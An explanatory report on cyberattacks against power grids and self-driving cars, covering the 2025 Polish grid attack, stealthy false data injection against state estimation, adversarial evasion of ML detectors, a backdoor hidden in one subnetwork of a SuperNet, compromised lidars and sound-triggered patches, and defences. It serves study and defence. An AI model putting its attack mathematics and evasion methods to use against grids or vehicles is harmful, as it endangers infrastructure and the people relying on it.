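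Both sides could be partly right. ESET attributed only the wiper, because it did not see how the intruders first got in. It suggested that another group might have prepared the attack, and noted that in Ukraine in 2025 one group had broken into organisations and then handed the access to Sandworm.

In July 2026, the UK and the EU sided with CERT Polska and blamed Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* describes "disruptive sabotage operations" against Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. Neither the UK's statement nor the EU's gives technical evidence about the attack. They may draw on secret intelligence as well as CERT Polska's findings, but outsiders can't check that. According to The Record, the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks, and Vladimir Putin called such European accusations baseless in June.

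### AI as the attackers' tool

The same attackers used a second wiper that day against a manufacturing company with no connection to the energy sites. CERT Polska thinks they chose the company because they happened to have access, and suspects that a language model wrote part of this wiper.

The suspicion that an AI model wrote some of the program rests on the part that overwrites files. That part differs in style from the rest and contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. It overwrites only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but does this so clumsily that it takes much longer than overwriting the whole file.

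By August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies had warned of intruders using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to investigate poorly protected programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in industrial equipment connected to the internet. Energy was among the sectors most affected. The agencies described reconnaissance and preparation, which may never lead to a stopped machine. AI helped the intruders write software for an attack on conventional equipment.

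### Later incidents in 2026

A cyber incident hit a small British power producer in July 2026. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed this but did not name the site, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Telegraph that the plant was offline for four days and that Iranian hackers were responsible. A government spokesperson said there was never a risk to the wider energy system, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days after cyber*.

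The government has not disclosed whether the intruders reached the plant's control systems or whether the owner disconnected the plant as a precaution, according to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told ITPro that, if the reports are correct, the intruders disabled a PLC that was open to the internet. That would make the case similar to the one at the smaller Polish plant, but with a much longer interruption. If the owner disconnected the plant instead, it stopped because its staff could no longer trust the controls, and the intruders may never have been able to command it.

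Other attacks on power companies did not affect the power supply. In September, intruders encrypted the office computers of Stadtwerke Landsberg, a German municipal utility, and disrupted its email and telephones. Its grid kept running, according to TD World's *Cyberattack on German Public Utility Highlights Broader Resiliency Landscape of Regional Power* (2026).

On 2 December, Kyiv's electricity distributor confirmed an attack on its website (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). Hackers replaced the homepage with a propaganda image and disrupted a service that residents use to cope with long power cuts. Russian strikes on energy facilities, not the hackers, had caused those cuts.

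## Can false measurements mislead the software and AI that run a grid?

False measurements that agree with each other can mislead a control room's software without triggering its standard check for bad data, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Using such measurements to overload a line or cause a blackout is much harder, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of this on a working grid. Machine-learning detectors catch many of these attacks in simulations, but some published scores overstate how well they work.

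### How state estimation checks its readings

State estimation, which infers the grid's condition from its meters, relies on the model

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m meter readings, such as the power flowing along each line, and e lists the meters' errors. The n unknowns in x are voltage angles, which measure how far the alternating voltage at each junction of the grid, called a bus, runs ahead of or behind a reference. The power flowing from bus i to bus j is roughly (θᵢ − θⱼ)/X, where θᵢ and θⱼ are the voltage angles at the two buses and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The matrix H collects these relationships, so it depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines.

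A grid has more readings than unknowns, and because of meter errors no single x fits them all. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that comes closest:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It then compares each reading with the value the meter should show if the estimate were right. The differences, z − Hx̂, are called the residual. The software raises an alarm if

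‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Engineers choose the threshold τ from the expected meter errors, so that honest readings exceed it only rarely, for instance 5% of the time.

A broken meter usually fails this test because it contradicts the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter considered an attacker who adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the voltage angles. The meters then show what they would show if the angles really had changed by c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

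(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

### Which meters to protect

Suppose three equally accurate meters read one quantity, whose true value is 10. The best estimate is then the average of the readings:

| Readings | Estimate | Difference of each reading from the estimate | Size of the residual |
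|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 16 | 12 | −2, −2, +4 | 4.9 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 10, 16, 16 | 14 | −4, +2, +2 | 4.9 |

If an attacker changes only one meter, its reading visibly disagrees with the others. Changing all three avoids this. If the utility protects one meter so that it always reads 10, the readings disagree again.

In the last row, the unaltered reading is the furthest from the estimate, so software that discards the most discrepant reading would discard that one and arrive at 16. The software therefore has to have a record of which meter is protected and favor its reading over the other two.

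On a real grid, a hidden attack must leave every protected meter's reading unchanged. No such attack exists if the protected meters' readings are enough to calculate the whole state, because any false change in the angles would alter at least one of those readings. This takes at least n protected meters in well-chosen places, since two on the same line add little more information than one.

One standard test grid has 118 buses, 490 meters and 117 unknown angles, so full protection would require securing at least 117 of the meters, or about a quarter. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) point out in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that the tamper-proof and encrypted equipment this requires is expensive. Operators can instead verify selected angles with phasor measurement units, which measure them independently.

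Liu, Ning and Reiter also simulated attackers who controlled a random 30% of the meters. They could mount a hidden attack about 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid and 60% of the time on a 300-bus grid. But controlling four meters was enough for a hidden attack at the weakest point of each test grid. A utility that can't protect a full set of meters would therefore gain more by protecting such weak points than by spreading protection evenly.

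### Four objections

Liu, Ning and Reiter themselves raised the first objection, that the attacker has to know H. Power companies usually keep this information secret, although some of it is public. Partial knowledge of the grid can even make an attacker easier to catch. When Hoque, Sharif and colleagues simulated attacks on a 14-bus grid in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (November 2026), attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other.

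An attacker might instead infer the relationships from a long record of past readings. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assume this in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection Attacks*, but call it a worst case and expect the attack to weaken when the data are scarce or out of date.

The attacker also needs to change many readings at once, which is easier if they can reach a place where readings come together. *Co-simulation for Cyber Security Analysis* (2017) identifies three places where an intruder could alter the data: the substation units that collect the readings, the communications network and the master unit in the control centre. In *A Case Study on Implementing False Data Injection Attacks Against Nonlinear State Estimation*, Konstantinou and Maniatakos (2016) modified the built-in software of such units and tested the attack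 on a 14-bus grid with demand data from New York. But an intruder with this much access may find it simpler to open breakers directly, as intruders did in Ukraine.

A third objection is that real grids are nonlinear. Full models replace Hx with a function h(x), which includes voltage levels as well as angles, and a change designed with the simpler model may then trigger the alarm. The weakness remains, though, for an attacker who knows h and the current state, because they can add

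h(x + c) − h(x)

Hoque and colleagues did this on the nonlinear 14-bus model, shifting one angle by 4 degrees while the alarm statistic stayed at 43.6. The result was the same on the 118-bus grid. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb, 2025) used a still more realistic model that included the motion of the generators, so the false readings also had to be consistent with how generators respond over time. In simulations of a 39-bus grid, this significantly restricted what a hidden attack could do.

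The most important objection is that a false estimate does no harm until a person or a program acts on it. It might hide an overload, or lead operators to shift generation and overload another line. But operators normally follow a rule called N-1, running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or generator, which leaves spare capacity on the lines.

In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated the programs that enforce this rule. Attacks designed without an accurate model of those programs caused no overloads. An attacker with an accurate model still had to control a large portion of the measurements and physically knock out a piece of equipment to cause an overload.

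A year earlier, the same team had studied an artificial 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that false data could cause overloads after the loss of a component. The two results are compatible because false data can use up the grid's safety margin unnoticed but causes an overload only when something else fails. A storm might cause that failure, but the attacker couldn't count on one.

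These checks don't cover all the software that acts on measurements. One exception is automatic generation control, which acts without an operator's approval. Li and colleagues write that small, coordinated errors can destabilise it, but they cite other work for this claim, and their own experiments are on state estimation.

### Tests on control-room equipment

In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and Sandberg (2010) went beyond purely academic models by testing hidden false data on real, state-of-the-art control-room software. The software ran a model grid of 14 substations and 40 lines and other connections.

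*Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) describes a test of a human operator in an electric company's laboratory. The researchers used real PLCs and a real operator's screen, with a commercial firewall between them. They altered the data so that the screen showed a coherent but false picture of the whole system. The operator responded with manual actions that caused a blackout and possible equipment damage in the test system. The attack falsified the display, not the state estimate, so the residual test was not involved. In a real control room, staff might have telephoned a substation or noticed a conflict with another data source.

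Papers on false data injection sometimes cite real intrusions as a reason for concern. The intruders behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout cut the power by sending commands to breakers, but Li and colleagues list it as an example of malicious data manipulation. A successful attack with false readings would be harder to recognise than the loss of readings in Poland, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

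### Detectors and adversarial examples

Since the residual test can't detect a consistent attack, many researchers have trained neural networks to tell normal readings from false ones. A network might learn, for example, that certain combinations of power flows almost never occur. But these networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, just like the networks that read road signs.

An attacker who wants to evade both checks looks for the smallest extra change δ that satisfies

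f(z + Hc + δ) = "normal", with δ = Hd

The first condition fools the neural network f. The second keeps the residual unchanged, because δ has the same form as the original attack. Unlike someone using a printed sticker, this attacker changes the measurements directly, but they must still be consistent with the physics of the grid.

In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) measured how badly this can impair a detector. They simulated grids of 14 to 300 buses with the linear model. An ordinary neural network correctly identified only 30% to 40% of the adversarial samples. When they added randomly generated extra values to each input, the rate rose to between 92% and 96%.

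Padding the input with zeros worked almost as well, at 93% to 95%. This suggests that the benefit came more from changing the input in a way the attacker didn't know about than from the random values. The team did not test an attacker who knew about the padding and adapted to it.

### Moving-target defence

Chen and colleagues instead tried to make the attacker's knowledge outdated. Their first method replaces the single neural network with ten slightly different ones that vote on each set of readings, and the operator regularly renews the group. An adversarial example that fools one network may not fool most of the others, and the group detected up to 94.2% of such attacks.

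Their second method changes the grid itself. Devices on some lines alter the lines' reactance every few hours, which changes H. In the example with three meters, suppose the change means the third meter should show 1.2 times the quantity. The true readings are then 10, 10 and 12. An attacker who doesn't know about the change adds 6 to each, which gives 16, 16 and 18. But if the quantity were 16, the third meter would show 19.2. The best estimate of the quantity is about 15.6, for which the meters should show about 15.6, 15.6 and 18.7. The altered readings differ from those values by 0.4, 0.4 and −0.7.

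These differences are small and could be mistaken for ordinary meter errors. A bigger change to the lines' settings would make the attack easier to detect, but it would also make generation more expensive. When Chen and colleagues used this method alone, they needed changes that raised the cost of generation by 1.6% to detect more than 99% of the adversarial attacks. When they combined it with the group of neural networks, an increase of 0.1% was enough.

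The team tested this on simulated grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses, generating data by randomly varying demand at each bus between 80% and 120% of its normal level. The attackers knew the old grid settings and the old neural network, but not the new ones, so the result depends on the operator making changes faster than an attacker can learn them. Fixed defences, including training on adversarial examples, detected none of the attacks when the attacker kept adapting to those defences.

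Chen and colleagues report one score, above 99%, for normal readings and ordinary false data together, with no separate false alarm rate. Even a 1% error rate on normal readings would mean about 14 false alarms a day if the detector ran once a minute.

### Readings that agree too well

An attacker who doesn't know H can train a neural network on past readings to generate false ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, October 2026) reports a flaw in such attacks. Real meters have small random errors, which the network can't predict and tends to smooth out, so its false readings are more consistent with each other than genuine ones.

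The usual test raises an alarm only when the residual is too large. Liu, Wu and Liu added an alarm for residuals that are too small. They tested this two-sided version on nonlinear grid models with 14 and 118 buses, using demand patterns from Texas and three published methods of generating false readings. The usual test detected at most 5% of the attacks, while the two-sided test detected 89% to 93% on the smaller grid and 99% on the larger one, with false alarms on about 4% of normal readings. The two-sided test needs no examples of attacks and almost no extra computing time.

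Detection fell to between 70% and 88% in tests where the meters' errors did not follow the standard bell curve or were correlated with each other. The team also did not consider attackers who know about the test and might add artificial noise to evade it. The test is also unlikely to catch the original 2009 attack, which adds Hc to genuine readings and so keeps their natural errors.

The study also tested detectors trained on that original kind of attack, which they recognised almost perfectly. However, one of them, a neural network, scored zero on all the generated attacks. A high score against one kind of false data may therefore be a poor guide to performance against another.

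### How data leakage inflates detection scores

A detector's score is meaningful only if the test data are new to it. Grid measurements change little from one moment to the next, so if researchers shuffle a recording and divide it at random, a half-second of data in the test set may be almost identical to one in the training set. This problem, called data leakage, can let the detector score well by memorising the training data without learning what an attack looks like.

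Hoque and colleagues measured the effect with a public dataset that combines network traffic and electrical measurements. It contains 1,529 half-second samples of normal operation and five kinds of attack. They trained the same detector, a set of decision trees, with four ways of dividing the data. The score below, macro-F1, combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, averages the result over all six classes and has a maximum of 1:

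| How the team divided the data | Score |
|---|---|
| At random, after shuffling | 0.96 |
| In unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Training on earlier data and testing on the next block, at eight points in time | 0.88 on average |
| Training on the first 75% and testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Leakage between neighbouring samples accounts for the drop from 0.96 to 0.93. The rest of the drop comes mostly from changes in the data over time, which a working detector would also face. Of four other types of model, three lost between 0.05 and 0.07, and a neural network that took five consecutive samples as input lost 0.12. That network had the highest score after shuffling, 0.99, probably because it could make the most use of the near-copies.

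Even 0.80 may be too high, because each kind of attack came from a separate recording session, and a detector could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. The amount of network traffic was among the most influential features, and it could easily differ between sessions for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores on this dataset as an upper limit.

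They then tested detection on real traffic from a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. The detector had data on which messages the devices sent and when, but not on the values inside. It detected 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that changed a value. The false alarm rate was 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, which the team says could lead staff to ignore the alarms.

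Hidden false data injection was even harder to detect. On the simulated 14-bus grid, a detector that combined network data with the residual flagged 6% of these attacks and 6% of normal samples, so it did no better than chance.

Tests that follow the estimated state over time did better. One looks for sudden changes, so an attacker can evade it by introducing the error slowly. Another learns which combinations of angles occur in normal operation and flags any others. Hoque and colleagues compared the two on the 118-bus grid, with 50 simulated attacks at each speed. When the false angle grew by 0.05 degrees per step, the first test detected 82% of the attacks and the second detected all of them. At 0.02 degrees per step, they detected 14% and 48%. The false alarm rate was 6.7% for the first test and 1.1% for the second. An attacker who changed several angles together in a normal-looking pattern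 might evade the second test, but the team left a full evaluation of this for later work.

### Forecasts and experimental controllers

An attacker can distort a demand forecast by falsifying its inputs, such as temperatures and recent consumption. The forecast can't be checked against meter readings until the day arrives, so the residual test offers no protection. Small errors can be expensive, as with the South Carolina utility's weather forecasts. Operators can compare several forecasts and keep plants in reserve, so a false forecast is more likely to waste money than to cause a blackout. Switching real appliances on and off is a different kind of attack because it changes the demand itself.

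Researchers are also experimenting with neural networks that choose control actions, such as switching a line or changing a plant's output. Given a false estimate of the grid's state, such a controller could choose an action that suits the estimate but is wrong for the real grid. An adversarial example might also cause a bad decision with a much smaller error in the estimate. A conventional program could check each action against the lines' limits before it is carried out, but it would approve a dangerous action if it used the same false estimate. The check needs measurements that the attacker can't reach through the same route, such as those a protective relay takes from the line beside it.

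## What has been shown about combined and coordinated attacks?

No publicly known attack has combined a software intrusion with a deceptive physical signal, such as a printed patch or a laser pulse. Researchers have tested parts of such an attack on image classifiers, in simulators and with a small test vehicle, but no real car has crashed or braked in these tests. Simultaneous failures of many devices are better documented, mostly from accidents and power grid simulations.

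These attacks require different access and do different harm, whether they use a hidden fault that takes effect during a storm, a patch that works only with a sound, or a million air conditioners switched on together. Evidence for one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to the others.

### Software that waits for a physical condition

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known real case of malicious software that waited for a physical condition, and it involved no AI. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It spread to many computers but did its damage only where it found a particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives. While it changed the centrifuges' speed, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. The attackers did not have to deceive a sensor with a physical signal because Stuxnet supplied the false data inside the control system.

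Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, hid a similar condition in a SuperNet, a large neural network that contains up to 10¹⁹ smaller subnetworks, all sharing the same internal numbers. The computer picks a subnetwork to suit current conditions. A car might use a slow, accurate one when it drives slowly through a storm, and a faster, less accurate one in sunshine.

Oygenblik and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and largely confined it to a single subnetwork. Ordinary tampering spreads to nearly all the subnetworks because they share weights, so a tester could find it by checking any one of them. The car would make a mistake only if it was using the affected subnetwork and the picture contained the trigger, a coloured square in these tests, so a storm alone would not cause one.

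An attacker would need to alter the model or its training data, perhaps as an insider or by tampering with a model that developers download. They would also need to know how the car chooses between subnetworks.

The team tested the backdoor on image files of road signs and everyday objects, without a car or a camera. Georgia Tech, where most of the team worked, reports a success rate of 99%. On road signs, the rate ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on the network and the targeted subnetwork. In subnetworks that the team had not targeted, the trigger usually worked about as often as expected by chance, but in one test on everyday objects it worked 72% of the time.

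If a share p of subnetworks reveal the backdoor, a tester who checks subnetworks at random needs 1/p checks on average to find it. In the team's samples of 1,000, between 4 and 67 subnetworks revealed the backdoor, which means 15 to 250 checks. The average over all the experiments was 66 checks, which is the basis for the claim that detection takes 66 times as much computing. A tester who wants a 95% chance of finding the backdoor needs about three times the average, or roughly 200 checks.

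The Georgia Tech team describes such a search as not feasible, which seems too strong, since the team completed its whole evaluation in about 100 hours on modest university equipment. A carmaker that uses only a few dozen subnetworks could also test them all. It is unclear whether any production car uses a SuperNet, which Oygenblik and colleagues call an emerging technology.

### A lidar that lies to its own car

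In *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker had compromised a car's lidar, through a tampered part or a malicious update, but could not reach its cameras or main computer. Encryption between the sensor and the computer would not help, because the sensor itself sends the false data. The computer can still check that each scan has a plausible number of points and arrives on time, so the team designed the false data to pass those checks.

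Researchers ran two simulated attacks on a version of Baidu's Apollo driving software that combines camera and lidar data. In one, a false object in the lidar data made the car brake hard. In the other, earlier lidar scans replayed in reverse order made the car drive into a stopped vehicle. The camera data was genuine in both cases, but Apollo appeared to rely more on the lidar for distance. The researchers also found that false camera data alone had little effect on safety.

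Neither attack was timed to a particular scene. The team also designed attacks in which the compromised sensor monitored nearby vehicles until a suitable one appeared, but tested these only on recorded drives, where the car could not react. They used no real vehicle, citing the price of lidars, which is more than $30,000 for one common model.

Their more effective defence estimates each object's position separately from the camera and the lidar, then compares the two. It reduced the rate of dangerous incidents to below 5% for every attack they tested. But when the sensors disagree, the defence treats the object as fake and ignores it, so an attack that removes a real object from the lidar data can still make the car miss it.

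### A patch that works only with sound

An attacker can combine two physical signals to mislead a car without access to its software. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024; first presented in 2023) describes a printed patch that misleads a detector only when sound blurs the camera's picture. Some cameras use motion sensors to steady the image. Certain sounds make these sensors register shaking that isn't happening, and the camera blurs the picture by compensating for it.

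In simplified form, the design minimises the average of

L₁(blurred picture) + λ · L₂(other pictures)

The first term is small when the detector makes the attacker's chosen mistake on a picture with the right blur. The second is small when the detector behaves normally on sharp pictures and on pictures with other kinds of blur, such as blur from a bumpy road. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

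Unlike an ordinary patch, which a test car might discover, this one should affect only the car that the attacker aims the sound at.

The team mounted a phone on a self-driving test vehicle less than 3 metres long and drove it towards the patch at 5 to 15 km/h on closed roads. They ran the detectors on the recorded video afterwards, so the vehicle never reacted to a false reading.

They scored each attack by its best 150 consecutive frames, about five seconds of video, which makes the results look better than an average over the whole approach would:

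| | Detector the patch was designed for | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real stop sign | 100% | 98% |
| Making a false stop sign appear | 86% | 64% |

The attack needed both the sound and the patch. With the sound alone, the detector missed the stop sign in only 3% of frames, and with the patch alone, the attack took effect in about 1%.

The attacker also has to study a camera of the same model and keep the sound source close to the car. The attack worked from the roadside at up to about 6 metres and weakened beyond that. The team tested only phone cameras. A car camera that doesn't use motion sensors to steady its image should not be vulnerable.

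Adding a second signal makes the attack easier to conceal but less reliable. If the sound produces the right blur 80% of the time, and the patch then works 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time.

VillainNet comes closest to combining a software compromise with a deceptive signal, because a visible mark triggers its backdoor, but the team added the mark to image files. Reviews of sensor attacks offer limited evidence on such combinations. Zhang and colleagues, for example, excluded network attacks from their survey, so it can't show how often researchers have studied sensor and network attacks together.

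### How fast grid frequency falls

Many devices that change their consumption together can disturb a grid even if each one is harmless. When consumption suddenly exceeds generation, the heavy rotors of the power stations supply the difference from their energy of motion and slow down. The frequency falls with them, at an initial rate of

df/dt = f₀ΔP/(2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the sudden shortfall in power and S the combined rating of the connected generators. The inertia constant H is the number of seconds the rotors' stored energy could supply the generators' full rated output.

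Suppose a 50 Hz grid has generators rated at 40 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), the unit for generator capacity, and H is 4 seconds. If it loses 1 gigawatt (GW) of generation, the frequency starts to fall by 50 × 1/(2 × 4 × 40), or about 0.16 Hz per second. The size of the grid and its inertia make a big difference:

| Generator capacity | H | Initial fall after losing 1 GW | Time to reach 49 Hz if nothing responds |
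|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GVA | 4 s | 0.16 Hz per second | 6.4 s |
| 40 GVA | 2 s | 0.31 Hz per second | 3.2 s |
| 400 GVA | 4 s | 0.016 Hz per second | 64 s |

In continental Europe, relays start to disconnect some customers automatically at 49 Hz. The last column shows how long governors and batteries have to respond before that happens, and they normally respond well within that time. Solar panels have no heavy rotor, so H tends to fall when they replace conventional power stations, unless operators add inertia or faster controls.

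A sudden 1 GW rise in demand has the same initial effect as the loss of a 1 GW power station. Switching on a million 1 kW air conditioners at once would cause such a rise.

### Hacked appliances

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who controls many internet-connected air conditioners, heaters and other high-power appliances. In one simulation, a 30% jump in demand made every generator disconnect. The attack would take about 90,000 air conditioners, which means the model's total demand was only about 300 megawatts, compared with a winter peak of about 500,000 megawatts in the United States.

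In Soltan and colleagues' model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 lines to fail in a cascade and cut power to 86% of demand. They also found that a rise in demand could be expensive without causing a blackout. A 5% rise at peak hours increased the cost of generation by 20%, because operators had to buy power from reserve plants.

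A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that these simulations had left out important protections. One is automatic load shedding, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls too low. This balances supply and demand before the generators have to disconnect, and utilities choose the blocks to spare places such as hospitals. Another is the built-in delay before a relay disconnects an overloaded power line. The delay is longer when the overload is small, so a brief disturbance may pass before the line is disconnected.

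Huang and colleagues included these protections in a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. When they repeated the earlier attacks, the grid did not black out. They then tried stronger attacks, including one in which the attacker controlled more than 8 million air conditioners. The most powerful attacks split the grid into separate islands and triggered some load shedding, but did not black out the whole system.

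This is good evidence that existing protections contain most of the effect, but some customers would still lose power, and each island would be more vulnerable to the next failure.

Cardenas later co-wrote a less reassuring study, *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022). It confirmed that the basic attack rarely works, causing a blackout in no more than about 4% of simulations on a 39-bus model of the New England grid. But an attacker who knew more about the grid's condition succeeded much more often, with fewer devices. One reason is that ordinary load shedding cuts demand evenly across the grid, which may not fix a shortage in one area. A modified load-shedding scheme reduced the attack's success rate.

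All three studies assume the attacker already controls the appliances. The creators of the Mirai botnet took over about 600,000 internet-connected devices in 2016, but these were mostly cameras, routers and similar equipment that uses little power. No one is publicly known to have caused a blackout through hacked household appliances.

### Vehicle chargers and solar inverters

Charging companies and solar equipment manufacturers often manage thousands of devices through one central system, so an intruder in that system could command them all without breaking into each one separately.

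Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos (2026), in *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure*, combined data on Germany's public chargers with a reconstruction of its transmission grid. In the worst case, an intruder who controlled two charging companies could overload two lines or transformers, which would exceed the N-1 safety margin. They did not simulate whether a blackout would follow, and they assumed the attacker knew everything about the grid.

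The team proposes dividing each company's control system into separate segments, so that an intruder in one can't command the chargers in the others. Splitting chargers evenly by capacity needed only 23% more segments than the best arrangement the team found, so a regulator could use this simple rule without much extra cost. However, the segments must not share a weakness, or an intruder could use it to enter them all.

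Evidence from real chargers is much smaller in scale. *DCeption* (2026) interfered with the wireless leakage of signals between real vehicles and fast chargers and tested attacks that slowed charging or overcharged the vehicle.

 The study discusses the use of many chargers against a grid but does not test it.

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. *From Caveman to COBA* (2026) simulates an intruder who sends coordinated commands to a fleet of inverters on an artificial 37-bus grid modelled on Hawaii, to find how large a compromised fleet would have to be to overload a transmission line. Results from a small, artificial island grid are a poor guide to what would happen on a continental one.

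European authorities are already acting on the possibility. In its proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the European Commission warns that "kill switches" could disrupt electricity grids, according to PV Tech's *'A growing sense of threat' underpins EU's cybersecurity act revision* (2026). In April 2026, the Commission restricted EU funding for projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers, as pv magazine reported in *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). An expert group that advises the Commission wants to go further and restrict components and software from such suppliers in every part of the solar market, according to pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026). The group's report does not represent the Commission's opinion.

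These measures reflect concern about what a supplier could do, and don't prove that one has attacked a grid. But remote shutdowns are possible. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were disabled.

### Fleets that failed together by accident

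Accidents show how a shared cause can make many systems fail together, which rarely happens when failures are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one car stops each day, and 100 will practically never stop on the same day. If the cars stop only when a shared service fails, and that service has the same daily chance of failing, all 1,000 stop together about once every three years. The average is one stopped car per day in both cases.

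On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo later explained that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up and some cars waited too long. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

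Such a queue can grow quickly even if every car and every assistant is working as designed. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive each minute, 600 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis also stopped in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some with passengers inside. Local police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a system fault. Neither this stoppage nor the one in San Francisco is known to have involved an attack, but both show that a fleet can block roads without a collision.

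Solar inverters have also failed together because they misread the same signal. In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused faults on transmission lines, and almost 1,200 megawatts of solar generation was lost. Many of the inverters had registered a brief voltage distortion as a steep fall in frequency, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. The distortion was natural and the grid survived, but the event is evidence that one misleading physical signal can affect many similar devices at once.

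### AI and the cost of finding software flaws

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand automated runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

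AI can also help an intruder exploit flaws after finding them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model that month on a simulated company network, where a complete intrusion took 32 steps. It was the first model to complete the intrusion, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders. Newer models have appeared since.

Neither test involved a car or a power plant. Making flaws easier to find makes the software part of a combined attack easier, but someone still has to place a physical patch or aim a signal at the right moment. An attack on a fleet through its central service needs no such physical work, so it probably benefits more from these tools. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws first, but the benefit depends on how quickly they can repair equipment already on the road or connected to the grid.

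## Which defences hold up, and what do they cost?

Masking, a defence that requires a lot of computing, can guarantee that a small sticker won't change how a model reads a road sign. In a November 2026 test, the guarantee covered 60% of signs. In Poland, simpler measures limited the harm, such as backups and controllers that kept working without the network.

Engineers can try to stop an attack by protecting the signal, the model or the controller, by comparing sensors, or by changing how an organisation runs its equipment. Stopping an attack early protects all the later stages, but a defence at the signal usually works against only one kind of attack. Later defences are more general, but they may react only when a car is already close to an obstacle.

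### Recovering a jammed lidar signal

Infrared filters and pulse fingerprinting keep some false signals out of the data, but researchers have defeated fingerprinting with a faster laser. A newer approach admits the false signals and then separates them from the real echoes.

For each direction, a lidar records the intensity of the returning light over time. It normally uses the strongest peak to calculate the distance and discards the rest. During jamming, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker, but the recording still contains the real echo.

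*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes PULSAR-Net, a neural network that uses full-waveform lidar recordings. Modern lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so it produces the same pattern in every receiver, while the real echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. The network finds the attacker's pulses and deletes them. The strongest remaining peak then gives the distance.

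The researchers trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a production-ready lidar with a real jamming laser. With the network, a detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. In simulations with several lasers firing together, the network recovered 83% to 90% of the lidar points, while subtracting the average signal of all the receivers recovered fewer than half.

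In the driving tests, the detector still missed about one vehicle in four. The team had no recordings of the same drives without jamming, so it's unclear how many of these it would have missed anyway. The tests also used only one known jamming method.

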